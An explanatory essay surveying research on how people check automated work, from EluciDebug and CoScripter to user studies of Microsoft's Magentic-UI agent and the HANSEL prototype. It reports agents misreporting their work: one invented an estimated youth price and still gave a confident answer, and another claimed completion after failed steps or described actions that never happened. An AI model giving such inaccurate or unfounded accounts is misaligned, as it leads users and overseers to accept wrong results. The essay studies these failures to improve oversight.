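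Pr(word | folder) = (p + count of the word in the folder) / (sum of p and counts over all words)

Here p is a small number, usually 1, that keeps a word's probability above zero when the word hasn't yet appeared in the folder. When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug increases p, as if the word had already occurred in more of the folder's messages. It also adjusts p as the user sorts more messages, so that an early correction keeps its effect. EluciDebug marks every prediction that a correction has changed, and users can undo as many steps as they like.

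### What people learned from the explanations

The researchers recruited 77 people from the local community and university, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Forty used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations and could correct its predictions only by putting messages into the right folder. Everyone started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

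The researchers measured the sorter's accuracy as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the sorter found. They also tested how well people understood the sorter by asking them to explain how it would classify twelve short messages.

| Average result | Sorting messages only | EluciDebug |
|---|---|---|
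| Messages sorted by hand | 182 | 47 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| Final F1, with the words used during the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1, with all words from the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

Each action by an EluciDebug user improved the sorter about twice as much as an action by someone who only sorted messages. But the people who only sorted messages got through so many more that their sorter ended up better once it could use every word. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when examples are scarce or the user wants fine control, and that sorting many messages may be the better choice when sorting is quick.

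The 52% gain in understanding came mostly from words that influenced the sorter despite having no obvious link to a topic. EluciDebug users scored 6.8 out of 8 on these, compared with 2.8 for the others. The comparison somewhat favors EluciDebug, because only its users could see a panel of important words during the test, like the one in the program. Most people in both groups got every question about the effect of folder size wrong. EluciDebug users averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on these questions, even though the program's explanation was sound and complete and the bar chart had been on their screen for half an hour.

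Both groups could easily judge the results, since almost anyone can tell a message about hockey from one about baseball. The experiment tested whether people could find out why the sorter was wrong and correct it, not whether they could tell that it was wrong.

### Computed explanations and written ones

The Whyline and EluciDebug compute their explanations from the system they explain. Each event in Ellen's diagram came from the recording of her game. The size of "stanley" in the word cloud comes from the same probabilities EluciDebug used to put the message in the hockey folder. Such an explanation can leave things out, and people can misread it, but it cannot include a cause that played no part unless the tool has a bug.

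By contrast, a language model writes the explanations in a web agent's trace, such as "I selected all customers assigned to the departing colleague". Such a sentence may well be accurate, but nothing in the process guarantees that it matches what led to the click or mentions everything the user would want to know. Researchers have measured how much coding agents' reports leave out. In EluciDebug's terms, a written explanation may be neither sound nor complete, and the reader can't tell from the wording which parts to doubt.

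The log is closer to the Whyline's recording, because the surrounding software writes it as the actions happen. A tool could use the log and the captured pages to compute accurate answers to many "why did" questions. If a customer has the wrong owner, the tool could work back from the changed record to the click that changed it and the list of customers selected at that moment. It could not explain why the agent selected them.

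### What a "why didn't" answer would need

The office worker might notice that one customer, Acme, still belongs to the departing colleague, and want to know why. People who used Magentic-UI likewise wanted to see what the agent had failed to find. To answer such questions, a Whyline for agents would need a list of things that could have happened, a way to find what prevented each one, and a record of how that obstacle arose during the run.

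The Whyline builds its list of questions from the program's code, which contains every change the program can make. An agent has no such list of possible changes, because it could have clicked anything on any page it reached. A tool could build the questions from the application's records instead, with one for every customer whose record did not change. The answer for a customer such as Acme would depend on what happened to that customer.

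| What happened | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Acme changed owner, but the worker is looking at an outdated page | The current record in the application |
| Acme was on a page of the list that the agent never opened | The pages captured during the run |
| The agent selected Acme, but the change was not saved | The log and the page captured after the click |
| Acme was on the page, and the agent passed over it | No record outside the model |

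The first three need only good records, and they resemble answers the Whyline could give. The last is harder. The Whyline could find the single condition that blocked the instruction in Ellen's game, but an agent's decision to skip Acme has no such condition in fixed code. The model calculates its next action from the whole request, the page and the history together, so a slice of that calculation would include everything the model had read. EluciDebug's approach does not help much either, because it depends on a sorter simple enough to show in full, and a web agent needs a far more complex model.

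Developers who build agents can also change something and run the agent again. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that work by messaging each other. It saves the agents' state before each message, so a developer can go back to an earlier point, edit a message and see what the agents do differently. Two web searches in the paper ran to 71 and 90 messages and ended in wrong answers to factual questions. The five Microsoft developers interviewed for the paper found such long exchanges cumbersome to read. Fourteen people then used the tool on these failed searches. They mostly tried giving more detailed instructions, simplifying the task or changing the plan.

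Rerunning could show the office worker whether Acme would have moved if the request had mentioned dormant customers. That would be evidence about the cause, though weaker than a slice, because a model may act differently on a second run even if nothing changes. Epperson and colleagues say that telling whether an edit had any effect remains a problem. Rerunning is also much riskier with customer records than with factual questions, because a second run could reassign customers again or send them more emails unless the worker has a safe copy of the application to try it on.

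An agent could also be designed to leave something the software can trace. Before changing any records, it might write its selection as an explicit rule, such as "owner is the departing colleague and status is active", and ordinary software could apply the rule to the customer list. The answer to "Why didn't Acme move?" would then come from the rule and Acme's record, which lists its status as dormant.

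## CoScripter: office web tasks recorded as readable scripts

CoScripter, at first called Koala, recorded what a person did in a web browser as steps in near-English and could then repeat them. IBM gave it to its employees in November 2006. Users could read the steps before the computer took them, which gave them a chance to catch a mistake in time. CoScripter is probably the closest ancestor of an agent that works in a business web application.

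### Recording a task and playing it back

*CoScripter*, by Leshed, Haber and colleagues, describes the tool and the needs it was meant to serve. The researchers interviewed 18 employees with a median of 24 years at the company. Fourteen talked about the online expense system, and at least eight mentioned processes they found hard to remember. Thirteen relied partly on trial and error to get through unfamiliar procedures.

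CoScripter ran in a sidebar of the Firefox browser. It recorded each action as a line of text, such as "click the Search button", and users could edit the text to change what a script did. Greasemonkey, an earlier extension that alters web pages, instead required detailed knowledge of JavaScript (Mozilla, 2007).

CoScripter replayed a line by guessing which link, button or box on the current page the words referred to. According to *Social Scripting for the Web* (Law, 2007), CoScripter could run the whole script at once or go one step at a time, showing the user which button came next. If a line contained the word "you", the script paused for the user to do something, such as type a password. A "personal database" held values that differed between people, such as phone numbers. Scripts went onto a shared wiki unless their creators marked them private.

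An invented script for the departing colleague's customers might look like this:

1. click the "Customers" link
2. enter your "departing colleague" into the "Owner" textbox
3. click the "Search" button
4. click the "Select all" checkbox
5. click the "Change owner" button
6. enter your "new owner" into the "New owner" textbox
7. you check the selected customers
8. click the "Save" button

An office worker can see from these eight lines that the search uses only the owner's name, so the script will move dormant customers along with active ones. A web agent might have decided whether to include dormant customers without telling anyone. The worker can also see that no step deletes anything and that the script will stop before it saves.

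The script's effects also depend on the application or on stored values. "Select all" may select every customer or only the 25 on the first page. Saving may send each customer an email. The personal database may still hold the name of whoever took over the last time somebody left, and the script would then run without errors but give the customers to the wrong person.

Reading a script can expose a plain mistake, though. Udell (2007), in *the social scripting continuum*, tried a public script for updating a Facebook status and found that its fourth step clicked "Password" instead of the "Login" button. The script had this bug even though Tessa Lau, one of CoScripter's developers, wrote it. Anyone who has logged in to a website could find that error by reading the script.

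### Ten months inside IBM

About 1,200 employees registered and 601 tried the tool. After more than ten months, 54 were active users, meaning they had run scripts at least five times, over a week or more, and at least once in the past two months. Another 43 had been active and stopped. Leshed and colleagues were impressed that 54 people had chosen to use the tool, which seems fair for an experimental add-on, but most people who tried it did not keep using it.

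Of the 601 people, 465 ran a script that somebody else had created. But users edited, rated, tagged or commented on fewer than 10% of other people's scripts, so a newcomer seldom had colleagues' feedback to show whether a script worked. The shared wiki also led to errors that users didn't notice. One man edited a colleague's script without realizing he was changing it for the colleague too. Another had deleted the entire contents of a script and found out only during the research interview.

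The researchers emailed people who had stopped using CoScripter, and 30 replied. Ten of them described reliability problems, by far the most common complaint about the tool itself. Four of the eight regular users interviewed had similar trouble. When a script had an instruction to click the "Health" link and the page had no such link, CoScripter could click a different link and continue. The eight interviewees were comfortable with technology, and five had written macros or scripts before, but only two claimed expertise in software development.

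One of them had Windows run his script in the background, six times each weekday, to send a message through an online paging tool. He no longer saw CoScripter running, so he would not have seen a wrong click. Another stepped through a script at least 28 times, until he knew the procedure by heart. He also pasted the text of scripts into emails to colleagues he described as afraid of new technology, and they followed the steps by hand, which is decent evidence that ordinary employees could read the scripts. But finding a wrong step is harder than following the steps, and the researchers did not test whether people could find one.

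### "Completed successfully"

CoScripter is a system for programming by demonstration, in which the user shows the computer a task and the computer generates a program for it. *Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) draws lessons from CoScripter and two earlier systems. In CoScripter, a single wrong guess in the middle of a script usually made the later steps go wrong too, yet the system still displayed a message that the script had completed successfully. Few users watched closely enough to notice. Lau gives no figures for how often this happened, and the observation comes partly from informal feedback, but it is an early description of false acceptance on the web. As in many agent runs, the cause was that the closing message did not depend on the state of the application.

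CoScripter used plain text to earn users' trust by letting them see that it would do nothing unexpected. Sheepdog, which learned to configure Windows computers from recordings of experts, produced a statistical model instead, and users could only see what it would do by running it. System administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau argues that 99% accuracy is not good enough if the remaining 1% can be destructive.

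A program shown as text can still be hard to understand. SMARTedit, a text editor that learned repetitive edits, described making text bold as "set the CharWeight to 1". Its users complained, because they wanted descriptions that matched how they thought about the job, such as "delete all hyperlinks". An agent's log has the same problem when it records a click at screen coordinates.

Lau also counts supervision as part of the effort that automation requires. Several CoScripter users said that finding the right script took longer than doing the task by hand. The verdict in Lau's title did not hold for every system. *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) describes a task-learning feature that became part of a command system the US Army uses widely.

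### Looking for the fault in a broken web program

A user who does suspect an error still has to find it, which is hard in web programs because they depend on sites that change. Kuttal, Sarma and colleagues studied this problem in *How End-User Programmers Debug Visual Web-Based Programs* (2020), using Yahoo! Pipes, a service that has since closed. People used it to build mashups, programs that combine data from several websites, by connecting boxes on a canvas. In an earlier survey, 31.6% of such programs linked to a page that no longer existed or could not be reached.

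The participants were 16 students from fields such as finance and the natural sciences. All knew at least one web language, but none had a background in computer science beyond what their majors required. Each received two mashups about movies, with three planted bugs in each, and a description of the correct output. The bugs produced error messages in only one of the mashups. Half of the students used ordinary Yahoo! Pipes, and the other half used it with an added tool that listed the bugs, highlighted the faulty boxes and offered hints.

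| Out of 24 chances in each cell | Bugs with error messages | Silent bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Found, ordinary Pipes | 17 | 11 |
| Fixed, ordinary Pipes | 9 | 3 |
| Fixed, with the tool that pointed out the bugs | 20 | 20 |

The eight students without the tool spent 73% of their time searching for the bugs and for information about them, with individual figures from 65% to 87%. Kuttal and colleagues explain this behavior with information foraging theory, which compares a person's search for information to an animal's search for food. The person moves between patches, such as web pages or parts of the program, and follows cues, such as a link's label, that seem to lead to the prey, here a bug or its fix. People decide whether to follow a cue by weighing what they expect to find against the effort of getting there, and they wander when the cues are poor. One student who failed to fix most of the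 bugs switched between Google and the editor 22 times in half an hour.

Silent bugs offer few cues, and the students visited more places looking for them. Only one of the eight found the silent bug inside a smaller program nested in the main one. Students in both groups relied most on the program's output, which is encouraging for an office worker who has the application open. But like the volunteers in the spreadsheet experiments, the students knew there were errors to find, and they had a written statement of what should appear. The comparison is also small. Because the tool located the fault for its users, the bottom row mainly shows how much of the difficulty lay in that step.

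### ReUseIt: workflows from an agent's own attempts

An agent can handle a pop-up window that would break a recorded script, but it may act differently from one run to the next. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) tried to make agents more repeatable by giving them a written workflow built from their own earlier runs. The study used Magentic-UI with GPT-4o, now an old model, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

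ReUseIt takes a request, such as a flight search, and generates variations with different cities, ticket types or websites. The agent attempts each variation five times. A language model then derives condition checks from the failed runs, for example that a box must show exactly the value the agent entered. It also derives fallback actions from the successful runs, for recovering at the steps that tend to fail, and attaches both to a list of the main steps. Building a workflow for one of the study's six tasks takes 15 to 53 minutes if the runs go one after another.

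When the agent later follows the workflow, the system takes a screenshot at each check and asks the model whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the agent retries the step up to three times. If the retries fail, the system sends the user a message explaining where the agent got stuck, why, and what might help. A check like this could catch an error Liu and colleagues observed on Google Flights, where the agent chose a round trip for a user who had asked for a one-way ticket.

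On fifteen tasks and their variations, the agent succeeded in 24.2% of runs by itself, 70.1% with ReUseIt's workflows, and 50.1% with the workflows but without their fallback actions. When given a detailed record of a previous successful run, roughly what a CoScripter script contains, it succeeded in only 41.4%. Unlike software that replays a script, a model that reads one still chooses each action itself. GPT-4o graded the runs and agreed with a human on 78% of the 45 verdicts that the researchers checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

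The studies with people were smaller. In the first, six employees of a large company, all daily users of language models, examined recordings of three failed runs each. They needed about 15 minutes to find the problems and about another 15 to write guidance, although runs of these tasks typically lasted one to three minutes. One participant said that by then they could have done the task themselves. Their corrections raised the agent's success rate by only about five percentage points.

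In the second study, nine employees, four of them from the first, judged recordings on slides and rated the messages and the effort of giving guidance under three conditions. For ReUseIt, two-thirds of the ratings were positive, compared with 41% for an agent with an ordinary plan and 15% for an agent with no plan. Participants also wrote 9 pieces of guidance for ReUseIt and 17 for each of the others. But the ReUseIt runs were probably more successful, which would reduce the need for guidance however clear the messages were. Liu and colleagues did not measure how accurately people told successful runs from failed ones.

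One participant liked ReUseIt because its checks showed where the agent was likely to fail, so there was no need to watch everything. That saves effort, but ReUseIt bases its checks on past failures. If every run skipped dormant customers and ended without an error, no run would count as a failure, and ReUseIt would not add a check for the skipped customers.

### A repeatable script and a single run

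CoScripter's scripts were less fixed than the usual contrast with agent runs suggests. Colleagues could edit a shared script. Its steps were still more stable than their effects, because websites changed and the parser sometimes clicked the wrong thing.

| | CoScripter script | Agent run | ReUseIt workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read beforehand | Every step | At most a plan | Main steps, checks and fallbacks |
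| What happens next time | The same steps, unless someone edits them | The model chooses its actions again | The same outline, with actions chosen again |
| If the page is not as expected | It stops or clicks something else | The model improvises | The model retries, then asks the user |

A fixed script still has the advantage that one careful check can serve for many runs. *A Conversational Interface to Web Automation* (Lau, Cerruti and colleagues, 2010) applied this in CoCo, an assistant that took short commands by text message or email. When a user sent "forward my phone", CoCo searched for a matching script, sent back its steps and waited for approval. The next time, it ran the script without asking. Because CoCo stored the approved steps rather than the wording of the command, a new phrasing that led to the same script needed no new approval. An agent that composes its actions afresh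 on each run has no fixed list of steps to approve. The user can only approve its plan, and afterwards has a longer record to check, in which only some steps matter.

A readable script also lets someone other than the user check it. A browser extension presented at PPIG (2025), a workshop on the psychology of programming, has a helper set up an online task for someone with mild cognitive deficits. In an office, the colleague who knows the customer system best could review a script once for everyone.

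CoScripter scripts are easy to read partly because they do so little. Users asked for ways to repeat steps and to make steps conditional. Bogart, Burnett and Cypher examined more than 1,400 public scripts and found that people had invented workarounds for repetition. Leshed and colleagues worried that running a script with such features would be like using a debugger. A web agent can repeat steps and follow conditions without users having to write them into a script, but the choices about when to do so are then made inside the model during the run.

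Repeatability helps office workers more with frequent tasks than with rare ones. Someone who forwards calls every evening can check a script once and reuse it for months. Reassigning a customer list happens only when a colleague leaves, and the website may have changed before the script is needed again. ReUseIt's approach would also be awkward for this task, because its twenty or so practice runs would need a test copy of the customer records.

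## Magentic-UI: what people miss when they read an agent's trace

A CoScripter user could read a whole script in a minute, before it ran. Someone who returns to a finished agent run has much more to read, and the agent has already acted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's work, using Microsoft's Magentic-UI. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so the three studies had 28 participants.

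### How Magentic-UI builds its trace

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model called the Orchestrator writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept. The Orchestrator passes each step to a helper, such as one that operates the browser. The helper sends back a list of its actions and a screenshot of the page it ended on. The Orchestrator judges whether the step is complete, and after the last step it writes the final answer.

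Each step of the plan appears as a banner that contains descriptions of its actions. When a step ends, its banner collapses so that the text doesn't overwhelm the reader.

A folded banner therefore means only that the model judged the step complete. On most web tasks, nothing on the page confirms that judgment. Mozannar and colleagues also tested the agent on WebGames, a set of browser puzzles that reveal a password when solved. The agent revised its plan in 53% of these tasks, about as often as it failed, because the missing password showed that it had not succeeded. On other benchmarks, it had to decide for itself when to stop.

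How long a run takes is a weak hint about whether it succeeded. In a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and unsuccessful ones 237 seconds, so an unusually slow run is a reason to look more closely.

### Sixteen wrong results in 31 attempts

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at the same time. They could edit its plans, take over the browser and try again. The researchers then checked whether each completed attempt produced a correct result. They graded leniently, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

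| Task | Wrong results | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart | 1 of 9 | The trace listed three items, but the cart held two |
| Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to some of the recipes |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent could not find the youth price and estimated it |

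Some participants saw a problem but could not get the agent to fix it, so not all sixteen cases were false acceptances. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent made up an estimate for the youth price. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed: Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Most participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran, and would probably have missed the assumption if they had.

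Four participants focused on the final result instead of the trace, and four others looked further only when something in the result seemed wrong. This is a sensible way to save time and would catch an absurd price, but it misses errors that don't look wrong, such as a plausible estimate or a list with one recipe too few. Even suspicion did not always lead to a check. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

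Nine of the twelve participants complained that the text, plans or screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful. Even so, 75% agreed that the interface was easy to use, according to Mozannar and colleagues, who report on the same session. People can find an interface easy to use and still be unable to tell whether the agent's work is right.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

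For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin's team tried to make the trace quicker to review. They made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A **flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
- A **citation** summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A **specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes did not want to bring guests.

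All three came with highlighted screenshots, and the full trace stayed available beside them. The summaries matched the agent's account even where it was wrong. If the agent reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the specification showed a check mark.

Participants reviewed finished runs by GPT-4o on questions with one right answer. One question was which gyms within 200 meters of Tompkins Square Park in New York offer classes before 7 a.m. The agent answered that there were none, but there were three. Participants judged each answer correct or incorrect, or said they didn't have enough information to confirm it. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

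| Summary | Right judgments on wrong answers | Right judgments on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the comparison is weak. On the wrong answers, each summary beat the next by only three judgments, and each had its own questions, which may have differed in difficulty. "Insufficient information" also counted as right for both wrong answers in the citation condition, but for only one of the two in each of the other conditions.

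Time is another possible explanation. People spent more than two minutes longer with the specification than with the other summaries. They also went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some complained that the list was disconnected from the account of what the agent had done. The researchers wonder whether this gap helped by making people think harder.

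On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well each would support checking put it first, because of its detail. None of the eight put the flowchart first.

### A reasonable process as grounds for acceptance

The most prominent reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer, cited by six of the twelve, was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that the overall process "looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Another wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

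Comparing the agent's steps with one's own makes some sense, because a bad process is good evidence of a bad answer. In one task, the agent had to find hikes that people with children had recommended, and a participant caught the error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. People can also make this comparison without knowing the right answer.

A good process is much weaker evidence of a good answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan but carry out one step badly. Another question asked for the worst-rated series with more than one season that starred Ted Danson and was available on Amazon Prime Video. Any reasonable search would list the actor's series, look up their ratings and check which ones Amazon offers. An agent could misread one rating and still follow all of these steps.

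Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent follows a sensible outline in 95% of its correct runs and 80% of its wrong ones, and that half of its answers are wrong. Seeing a sensible outline then raises the chance that the answer is correct from 50% to only 54%. A flowchart can therefore reassure people even when it is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Four participants gave the related reason that they could see evidence for the answer. But some did not open all the screenshots, and a screenshot shows only what the agent looked at. For example, an office worker could see a real screenshot of 25 reassigned customers even though the departing colleague had 60.

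*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a larger experiment not limited to employees of one technology firm, found similar trust in plausible plans. It analyzed how 248 people from an online platform worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5 on six simulated everyday tasks. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. One flawed plan put two transactions, buying euros and then selling dollars, into a single step. The software could carry out only one action per step, so every run of the unedited plan failed. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who saw it unedited trusted it.

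About half of the participants, 127 people, could not edit the plans, so their answers show how well they could tell good plans from bad. They trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, 87% of the time on average (calculated from the published table). Participants who could edit the plans were no better at judging which ones to trust. The flaws were partly technical, and participants knew the rule about single steps only from a tutorial. One flawed plan still led to the right result in about three-quarters of runs.

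### Requirements and assumptions beside the full trace

The interface in the third study combined the most promising ideas. It kept the full trace and added highlights to the text and screenshots. It listed the requirements below the agent's answer, with a green check mark for completed, a yellow question mark for unknown and a red cross for contradicted. It listed the assumptions after the requirements. Clicking any item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and screenshot.

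Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with a reproduction of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers were wrong. The agent used GPT-5, and the researchers again wrote the lists and highlights by hand. Participants had to answer yes or no, with a soft limit of five minutes per task, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

Overall, people made 35 correct judgments out of 48 (72.9%) with the ordinary trace and 37 out of 48 (77.1%) with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not report how many errors of each kind people made, but the numbers can be calculated from their table of averages.

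With the new interface, people accepted all 24 correct answers and rejected 13 wrong ones, for a total of 37 right judgments. They accepted the other 11 wrong answers. With the ordinary trace, those who rejected correct answers had an average confidence of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which fits exactly two ratings, a 1 and a 2. People therefore accepted the other 22 correct answers and rejected 13 wrong ones, for a total of 35 right judgments. They again accepted 11 wrong answers. The other confidence averages also fit these counts.

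| Judgment (counts calculated from the paper's table) | Ordinary trace | Confidence | New interface | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Accepted a correct answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

The new interface did not reduce false acceptances. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people would otherwise have rejected. This result is less encouraging than it looks from overall accuracy, because accepting a wrong answer leaves the mistake in place.

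People's confidence was also a worse guide to errors with the new interface. With the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about might have caught some errors. With the new interface, this difference disappeared, and people were slightly more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

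The researchers suspect the green check marks. These came from the agent's own account, whereas in What You See Is What You Test, a cell's border turned blue because the user had judged a value. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, so a reasonable list can mislead people just as a reasonable process can. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI-generated answers to questions about documents. Explanations written by a language model made checking faster, but people relied more on the AI, which was associated with being worse at catching its errors.

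### How much the third study can show

People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. Across all judgments the difference was only 12 seconds.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express these differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Their 95% confidence intervals are wide:

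| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer correctly | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Only the interval for the effect on confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the 22 false acceptances are independent, although at most twelve people made them. The effect on accuracy is just as uncertain, since there could be a large improvement that a study of twelve people was too small to detect.

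Participants could also use any website they liked, and many simply did the task themselves, so the results do not show how well people find errors from a trace alone. The researchers think this freedom may have evened out performance between the two interfaces. Several participants said they would not put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

The agents have also changed since then. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are older models, and Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* introduces a successor to Magentic-UI with a redesigned app. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these studies, where at least half of the answers were wrong by design. The remaining mistakes could be harder to find, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

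### Who would write the list of assumptions?

Participants liked seeing the assumptions. One task was to find a link to dog genome files, and a participant appreciated seeing that the agent had chosen the most common breed when others were possible. They would have had to read a lot of text to find this in the ordinary trace. Three people disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. When a list was short or empty, two people suspected that something was missing.

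They had good reason to be suspicious, because in a working product a model would have to write the list, and it can list only the assumptions it recognizes. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* with three research agents, which search for sources and write long answers. They removed details such as the period or place from the questions, then scored the answers against the original questions. Most often, the agents answered without any sign of noticing that something was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking.

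For three of the four kinds of change to the questions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers without them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the larger gaps. The citations supported the answers about as well as before, so someone who checks an answer by its sources could find that every source supports it and still miss that it addresses a different question.

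Agents that carry out tasks have the same problem with unstated limits. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks with five recent models, each in four software frameworks. When they left constraints unclear or unstated, such as which data the agent was allowed to open, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73 points.

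The agents were unlikely to follow a rule they hadn't been told, so this drop measures how much depended on what the user left unsaid. In many of these runs, a report that the task was complete would have been accurate. A list of requirements would have helped only if it included the missing rule, which only the user knew.

### Users who change their minds about what is correct

The participants in the first study often did not know in advance exactly what they wanted. The aquarium charges different prices on different days. Three people noticed this, and one wanted the average price, another the highest price and another only weekend prices. Seven people changed their request after seeing some of the results, for example by adding dishes once they had seen the menu. One saw that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough".

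*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people who grade language model outputs, found that participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but also had to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. It calls the resulting change in criteria "criteria drift". A user's standard for a correct result is therefore less fixed than spreadsheet experiments with planted errors suggest. A user may accept a result now and reject it tomorrow without any new facts.

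The benchmark that supplied the questions for the later two studies avoids this difficulty by setting one expected answer for each question, often the one that is easiest to reach. For example, the expected answer to a question about shipping prices is for a parcel that is not going to a home address, because a home address would require ticking a box.

Magentic-UI's agent behaved in much the same way. The Seattle Children's Museum shows all its prices on one page, and the agent consistently assumed there that the family lived in Washington. The aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency, and the agent consistently assumed there that the family did not live in the state. It made opposite assumptions about the same family because the websites were laid out differently. A user who read only one of the traces would have had little reason to suspect this.

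Changing your mind about an answer is easy, but an office worker who decides afterwards that the agent shouldn't have moved dormant customers has to find them and move them back.

### Seeing what the agent did not do

Participants also wanted to know what the trace left out: information the agent had looked for and not found, sources it had never opened, and choices it could have made differently. One explained that with citations "we can only validate by the path they go through". Another trusted the agent to have searched completely, but said, "I can't really check that."

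This is close to the "why didn't" questions that people asked the Whyline, except that Whyline users had usually noticed that something was missing, and people here needed help to notice. In the third study, the agent once answered that no Isabelle Adjani film met the conditions, when *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To check that answer from the trace, a user would need to see which films the agent had considered and why it had ruled each one out.

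Two newer designs try to show this kind of information. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) shows the path an agent took alongside others it could have taken. In a study of 48 people doing data analysis, participants rarely thought of alternatives on their own, but they were less likely to rely too heavily on the agent when they could see the alternatives. This is more encouraging than the results for assumptions in Magentic-UI, although the tasks were different.

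*Atlas* (2026) displays a research agent's run as a tree, with branches for the paths it pursued, put off or ruled out, and a reason beside each one it ruled out. The tree could help with the Adjani question if the agent had considered *Nosferatu* and wrongly dismissed it. It would help less with the tuna recipes, because a recipe the agent never scrolled down to wouldn't appear in the tree.

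## HANSEL: checking an agent's answer on the live web page

Many people in the last Magentic-UI study checked the agent's answers by going to the websites and doing the tasks themselves. HANSEL is a research prototype meant to make such checks quicker. It reopens the few pages that the agent's answer came from, with the agent's searches and filters already in place.

### The case against reading logs

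Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, argue that the usual ways of showing an agent's work only let the user read. A log is complete but long. A written summary is short, but the model may describe a filter it never applied. A source link often opens the website's default page, without the location, filters and sort order the agent had set. A screenshot can show those settings, but the user can't change them.

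The HANSEL paper proposes that people check the agent's answer by acting on the page instead, and cites *To Trust or to Think* (2021) in support. That study found that design features that make people think reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did. The parallel is loose because HANSEL doesn't make users think, and they can glance at a highlighted page and accept the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that people should check the agent's work after the run, because they delegate tasks to save time and attention, and watching the agent uses up both. This seems right for the office worker, but the evidence on what people want is mixed. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019), which Zhang and colleagues cite, reports about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks. On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks. In *When Should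 Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 39 of 48 people preferred confirming the work at points during the run to confirming it only at the end.

The same paper offers some support for showing people the page. The researchers first watched eight people check finished runs by three commercial and open-source agents. The most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and what had happened on the page. In one run, the list recorded a click on July 4th but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so someone who read only the list would have missed the error.

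### How much of a run matters

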